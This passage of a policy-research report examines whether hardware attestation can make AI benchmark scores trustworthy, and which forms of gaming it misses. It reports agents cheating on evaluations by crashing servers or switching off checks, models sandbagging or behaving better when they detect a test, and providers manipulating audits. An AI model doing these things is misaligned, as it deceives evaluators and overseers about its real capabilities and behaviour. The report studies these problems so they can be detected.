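Some vendors have since changed their products. Privasys moved two components to attestation after the handshake on September 4. The researchers' September draft still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. Later that month, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) listed only versions before 1.16.0 as affected, which suggests that Edgeless Systems fixed the flaw in that release. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) reported a critical origin-validation flaw in another Privasys product,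 including its version for graphics processors.

SEAT, an IETF working group on attestation for TLS, handles the standards work. One vulnerable proposal was withdrawn on July 23. Its successor still sends evidence during the handshake but adds a second attestation afterwards. Sardar and colleagues reply that the first attestation remains open to relays and that the second makes it unnecessary. According to SC Media, the group is now including formal verification in its standards. Sardar's conference talk *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* presents a proposal that attests only after the handshake, though its formal analysis was still under way.

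Van Lare suggests attesting the enclave before any session exists, then giving it a secret for setting up the connection. Van Lare's employer, Anjuna, sells a system of this kind. The secret still has to reach the right enclave and stay there, so this approach also depends on the enclave protecting a key. TLSLatch, described in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, instead ties the evidence to state that belongs only to the current connection.

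### Remedies and their costs

An evaluator can choose to accept reports only from machines on a list of known hosts. *TEE Anchor* automates this check with a certificate in which an organization signs the permanent identifier of each of its processors. The verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. An attacker who steals a signing key from a different machine still fails, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that machine's identifier. The extra check took 5.2 milliseconds on Intel TDX.

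AMD and Intel have similar schemes, but each works only on its maker's chips. AMD's is meant for cloud companies, while Intel's lets any owners endorse their own machines. An older proposal, Data Center Execution Assurance, uses a separate security chip, or a software version of one, to prove that a machine is in a particular company's data center. This takes about 550 milliseconds with the chip and 300 with the software. Either delay is trivial in a run that lasts hours, but the evaluator has to trust an additional component.

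All these schemes identify who manages a machine, and they rely on that organization to guard it properly. If the developer owns the data center, the certificate will correctly name the developer, but the evaluator will be no better protected against the developer.

Repeating the run on hardware from several makers, with different operators, gives stronger evidence. The Ritual employee's analysis explains that one honest operator can expose a false result, but each additional operator that holds a secret is another place from which it can leak. For example, suppose each of *N* operators independently has a probability *p* of being compromised:

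P(all compromised) = *p*^*N*

P(at least one compromised) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* = 0.1 and *N* = 3, the chance that no operator is honest is 0.1%, but the chance that the test questions leak rises from 10% to 27%, and the computing bill triples. The comparison is less precise for agents because honest scores vary by several points between runs, so a small falsification could pass as chance. Splitting the secrets between operators with multi-party computation would limit the leaks, but that method was about 230 times slower in the TRUCE experiment.

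Reproducible builds remove the need to trust whoever built the image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that if one party alone controls the build, the others can't be sure the image matches the source code, even if they have read that code. The compiled program, the container and the final enclave image all have to be reproducible. Where this is impractical, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the program with its source or choose an image that a third party has already checked, though each option takes engineering work.

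Revocation limits the damage after a machine or an image turns out to be unsafe. With *TEE Anchor*, the owner can revoke a machine's certificate without waiting for the chip maker, and processing the revocation took less than 10 milliseconds. But a dishonest owner has no reason to report its own machine, so the evaluator needs a separate revocation list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that key services must reject old enclave images with known flaws. Otherwise an attacker could load one and use it to obtain the decrypted model.

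The evaluator could also own the machine, which protects the score better but exposes the developer's weights to theft. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite RAND's recommendation that the enclave resist physical attacks. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against such attacks, so their current processors do not appear to meet this condition on their own.

### Whether enclaves are a sound foundation

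Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider enclaves usable if all parties can audit the source code, no single party controls the build, and operators install security fixes promptly. In their paper, which is about running models for customers, they assume that the model owner, the data owner and the cloud company distrust one another. The guarantees are therefore weaker when a developer hosts its own test.

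Gloria Z considers a harder case, an international AI agreement that governments might try to evade. The essay treats software bugs, incomplete measurements and many hardware attacks as problems engineers know how to work on. Reproducible builds and open chip designs also seem achievable, but companies would have to invest in them. There is no settled way to trust the chip makers' keys or to show that no computing is hidden.

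The second problem is difficult because a small hidden share of processors can be enough. If an operator concealed 1% of a data center with 10,000 graphics processors, each performing 10^15 operations per second, the hidden processors would perform 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 116 days. Gloria Z nevertheless supports further work on enclaves, partly because companies already use them to sell private AI services, which gives them a commercial reason to fix the enclaves.

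Some critics of the essay reject its basic approach. One argued that companies have spent decades using the same technology to enforce copy protection and restrict what people can do with their own computers. Another warned that governments would turn privacy-preserving monitoring into ordinary surveillance. A more sympathetic reader disagreed about the main weakness, and thought Linux would be harder to audit than the chips. That reader also suggested that a law could give outside experts confidential access to chip designs.

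Skepticism about enclaves extends beyond AI governance. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, an Electronic Frontier Foundation article, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue that enclaves have not reconciled AI features with secure messaging. Glaze worked on the technology but called it a mistake to try to remove the host from the trusted parties. Glaze sees the realistic purpose of confidential computing as making it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data.

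The surveillance objection is weaker for a benchmark, where the enclave processes test questions instead of private conversations. The problem of the chip makers' keys is the same in both settings, but a chip maker has much less reason to forge a report for a customer's benchmark score than a government has to demand a forged report when national security is at stake.

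## Arguments about gaming that a valid attestation does not catch

If the chips work as described, their makers have kept the keys safe, and every signature is valid, the evaluator has strong evidence of which software ran and what result it produced. The result can still mislead readers. It may be the best of many attempts, the model may have trained on the test, or customers may get a different model from the one tested. The approved software may do something nobody wanted, and the model may behave differently when it suspects a test.

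### Many runs and one published result

Meta tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena. A developer could run each of that many variants in an enclave and publish only the best result, and the attestation report for that result would still be genuine.

A public log can expose selective reporting only if developers have to enter every run. The design by Schnabl and colleagues comes close to enforcing this when the test is secret. Only the enclave can decrypt the test, so the developer cannot run it elsewhere first, and the enclave publishes each result in a log before it shuts down. Whoever controls the machine could switch it off before a bad result appears, but the evaluator would notice that the test it supplied had no log entry. The log is much less useful for a public benchmark such as Terminal-Bench, which a developer can run on its own machines as often as it likes.

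Another published remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned experiments before they start. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require it. Researchers who have tried it generally recommend it, although it can cause stress and lengthen projects. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines reporting commitments made before a test with a log of the run.

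These proposals make it harder for a developer to redefine success after seeing the result. But like registration in a transparency log, they do not stop the developer from experimenting privately first.

An auditor with access to the company's records could look for the private experiments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit provides. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own evaluations and inspects samples of its testing logs and records of how it allocated computing power. Brundage and colleagues expect such an audit to detect cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud.

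Hidden benchmark runs are hard to find through computing records because they are small. For example, the Terminal-Bench 4.0 run that used 21.6 billion tokens took at most about 4.3 × 10^21 operations, assuming the model used 100 billion parameters for each token and about two operations per parameter. That is less than a two-thousandth of 10^25, the amount of training computation above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. An auditor looking for large undeclared training runs would probably miss a run this small. Only the highest level, AAL-4, aims to detect relatively small hidden jobs.

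### Training on the test

A hash of the weights identifies a model but does not reveal what the developer trained it on, which may include the test questions. Trask and colleagues cite two studies of this problem. Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such leaks raise scores, and that the increase is greater for larger leaks and larger models.

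Evaluators can avoid the problem by using questions that no model has processed before, as AVERI did in the Gemini pilot. In August 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched a program that tests models on hidden data (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The program starts with image analysis, so it does not yet help with agents.

Hiding a benchmark's questions doesn't undo past leaks, and a developer can still train on close copies without seeing the hidden questions. AILuminate, for example, includes public practice prompts. Training on them could raise a model's score by making it respond more safely to hazardous requests in general, in which case the higher score is deserved, or only by teaching it to recognize the benchmark's style, in which case the score is too high. An attestation report would look the same in both cases.

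To investigate past training, an auditor needs the training data. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors part of it at AAL-2 and all of it at AAL-3, along with cryptographic records of the training process. A text search could then find copied questions, but paraphrased ones would be much harder to spot.

### The version tested and the version sold

Companies have changed what investigators see without fixing the underlying problem. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters investigation of Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes how a platform could do something similar with a model by using a more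 lenient content filter during an audit and restoring the stricter one afterwards.

The attestation report from a test cannot prevent a provider from serving a different model afterwards. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, users can check that each answer comes from the tested model, which would also expose an honest mistake such as deploying the wrong version. But the check covers only users who perform it, so a provider could give them the tested model and everyone else a different one.

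Auditors can make the comparison on behalf of all users. At AAL-2, they would use statistical signatures to confirm that the deployed model is the one they audited. These tests have the weaknesses described earlier, including difficulty detecting quantized copies. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) goes further and checks the queries a provider has answered in use. It combines zero-knowledge proofs with random checks, and the chance that a dishonest provider escapes detection falls exponentially as the sample grows. However, the certificate covers whether a model treats groups of people equally, not how well an agent performs.

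A model can also change after it has been tested honestly. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the model version and safety settings it depends on, and to become invalid when these change materially. This requires either the company to report its changes or an auditor to monitor the system continuously.

### Approved code with unwanted effects

An enclave runs whatever program it receives, including one with mistakes. If the grading program accepts wrong answers, the attestation report will certify the inflated score. In the Gemini pilot, the outside parties could not check all the code for such mistakes.

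An agent can cheat even in a correct harness. Hamin and Edelman found models that crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness, or switched off checks in the code they were supposed to repair. Neither action necessarily changes the measured harness, so the hashes could all still match.

Reviewing the code before a run can catch some of these problems, and reading the logs afterwards can catch others. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) proposes that developers and benchmark designers analyze logs for every release. It also calls for compatible log formats and a public list of known problems for each benchmark, because reports of such problems are now scattered across blog posts, papers and social media.

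Log analysis conflicts with secrecy. For example, the enclave designed by Schnabl and colleagues gives readers no transcripts to examine. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires partial disclosure. Developers have to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks.

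Five random transcripts are enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones. In Dreadnode's study of Cybench, agents cheated in 33% of attempts when they had no instruction against it. At that rate, five transcripts would show no cheating about 14% of the time. With the severe instruction against cheating, the rate was 8.5%, and five transcripts would show none about 64% of the time.

### Models that recognize a test

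Some models may perform worse on purpose during an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. Schnabl and colleagues cite work by van der Weij and colleagues showing that language models can do this. A model that detects signs of a safety test might also behave better than it would with customers. In both cases the enclave would have run the right model on the right questions, so the attestation report would be accurate.

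Under the EU code, developers should minimize the risk of such deception. The code suggests varying the computing power, harness and tools, adjusting the prompts, and training the model further for the test. Developers must also match the harness and tools they expect customers to use, which may make the test harder for the model to recognize. The code requires at least "state-of-the-art" techniques but does not specify how well they must work.

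Examining a model's internals might reveal gaming that its answers do not. At AAL-2, auditors would use access to those internals to look for sandbagging. The EU code also says evaluation teams should receive the model's internal calculations and written reasoning where appropriate, as well as the version of the model with the fewest safety measures.

Trask and colleagues report that developers already give some evaluators direct access to weights for this kind of work, but mostly those with close ties to the company. In their double-blind design, an evaluator could submit code to examine the model's internals, but the developer would have to approve it. Protecting the developer's secrets can therefore limit the search for sandbagging.

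### Proof of execution and false assurance

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their proof that a guardrail ran as a proof of safety. For example, if the developer of a financial news agent finds a way around the guardrail, the agent could give bad advice with a valid proof attached.

The guardrail can also fail without such an attack. In a test by Jin and colleagues, the fact-checking program Loki detected 81% of false claims, and 29% of the claims it marked as false were true. They call the underlying problem a "misalignment of trust", because users may infer more from the proof than it establishes.

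One reply is that users should demand proof of a guardrail that experts consider good practice. Most casual users cannot judge a guardrail from its code, so researchers would have to agree on suitable ones by benchmarking guardrails and trying to defeat them. This makes the proof more useful, but users then depend on the experts' judgment as well as on the enclave.

Research on fairness audits gives a more precise account of how a bad system can look good, a practice known as fairwashing. Godinot and colleagues consider a company whose model makes yes-or-no decisions about people from two groups. The auditor calculates the share of positive decisions in each group, and the company passes if the gap is no larger than a tolerance ε. A company that would otherwise fail can change some of the answers it gives the auditor. The number it has to change is at least

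*m* ≥ (|*d*| − ε) × *n*_min

rounded up to a whole number, where *d* is the true gap and *n*_min is the number of people in the smaller group. If an audit has 400 questions, divided equally between the groups, and the gap is one percentage point too large, the company needs to change only two answers.

The auditor can include some questions whose true answers it already knows, for example from the company's public service. With *k* such questions among *n*, the chance of catching the company is

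1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)^*k*

where *q* is the probability that the company cannot recognize a given one of these questions. Even if it recognizes none of them, 20 known answers would expose two changes among 400 only about 10% of the time.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that when an audit relies on a model's answers, a platform with a large enough model can always game it without losing much accuracy. The paper therefore suggests requiring certificates from platforms.

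Godinot and colleagues instead hide which questions count:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a set of questions much larger than the audit needs.
2. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a digest, a short summary that can be used to detect later changes to the answers.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers to a secret selection of the questions. A cryptographic method called private information retrieval keeps the company from learning which ones.

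The company can no longer change just the two answers that matter. Godinot and colleagues prove that it has to falsify substantially more answers to hide the same unfairness, which makes detection more likely. The method adds little work when a model classifies records, but the extra questions could add a lot to an agent benchmark with tasks that last up to eight hours. It also doesn't stop a model from recognizing tests, because the model still reads every question.

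An enclave can block the two-answer trick if the measured program passes on the model's answers unchanged. This is a good argument for proving narrow claims, because the proof removes a kind of gaming that takes little effort and is hard to detect, even though other kinds remain possible. Jin and colleagues add that proofs help honest developers distinguish themselves in markets where buyers have little other reason to trust them.

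*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that evaluators preregister their methods and publish the specific claim their evidence supports. An attested benchmark could support the claim that a model with a given hash solved 80% of certain tasks in a certain harness, but not that the agent is reliable in general. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave.

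It is not known how often readers would confuse the two claims, and Jin and colleagues did not test how users understood their proofs. The risk of false assurance is a reason to word attested claims carefully, but a weak reason to omit the proof, because readers would then have to take even the narrow claim on trust.

### What audit proposals and rules require

The four assurance levels differ in the evidence an auditor would have about a run. Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

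| Level | Estimated cost | Evidence about what a run used | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests through an API and statements by the company | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | Samples of logs, computing records and statistical comparison with the deployed model | Undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Detailed logs and computing records with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties |
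| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Neither level includes hardware attestation. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought both might become possible in 2027 with enough investment. Even AAL-4 supplements attestation with several independent audit teams and rewards for whistleblowers, who might reveal a hidden run that no enclave recorded. Brundage and colleagues also warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

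The EU code has more legal weight, but following it is optional. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and enforcement by the European Commission starts on August 2, 2026. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

Those companies must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding systemic risks and explain how they ran and scored the tests. They must also describe the versions they sell and update the report after material changes, such as new tools or more computing power for each answer. Outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company may not store or analyze the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission.

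All of this could make gaming harder, but the code's rules on evaluations and reports do not require technical proof that the company's account is true. The code does mention attested enclaves as an appropriate way to protect unreleased weights from theft while a model is running. A company could therefore already have the necessary hardware but no duty to use it to verify a score.

NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft on testing language models, and invited comments until March 31, 2026. In August NIST published the first draft of a separate evaluation framework, AI 200-2. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that AI 200-2 offers organizations a four-stage method for designing their own tests, including tests of agents. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*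 (2026) excludes agent evaluations and refers readers to AI 800-2 and other guidance on topics such as harness design and sandbox settings.

None of these documents currently requires developers to provide technical proof of what an evaluation run used. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that future laws could endorse attested audits, partly because developers could then cover costs that regulators cannot easily afford.
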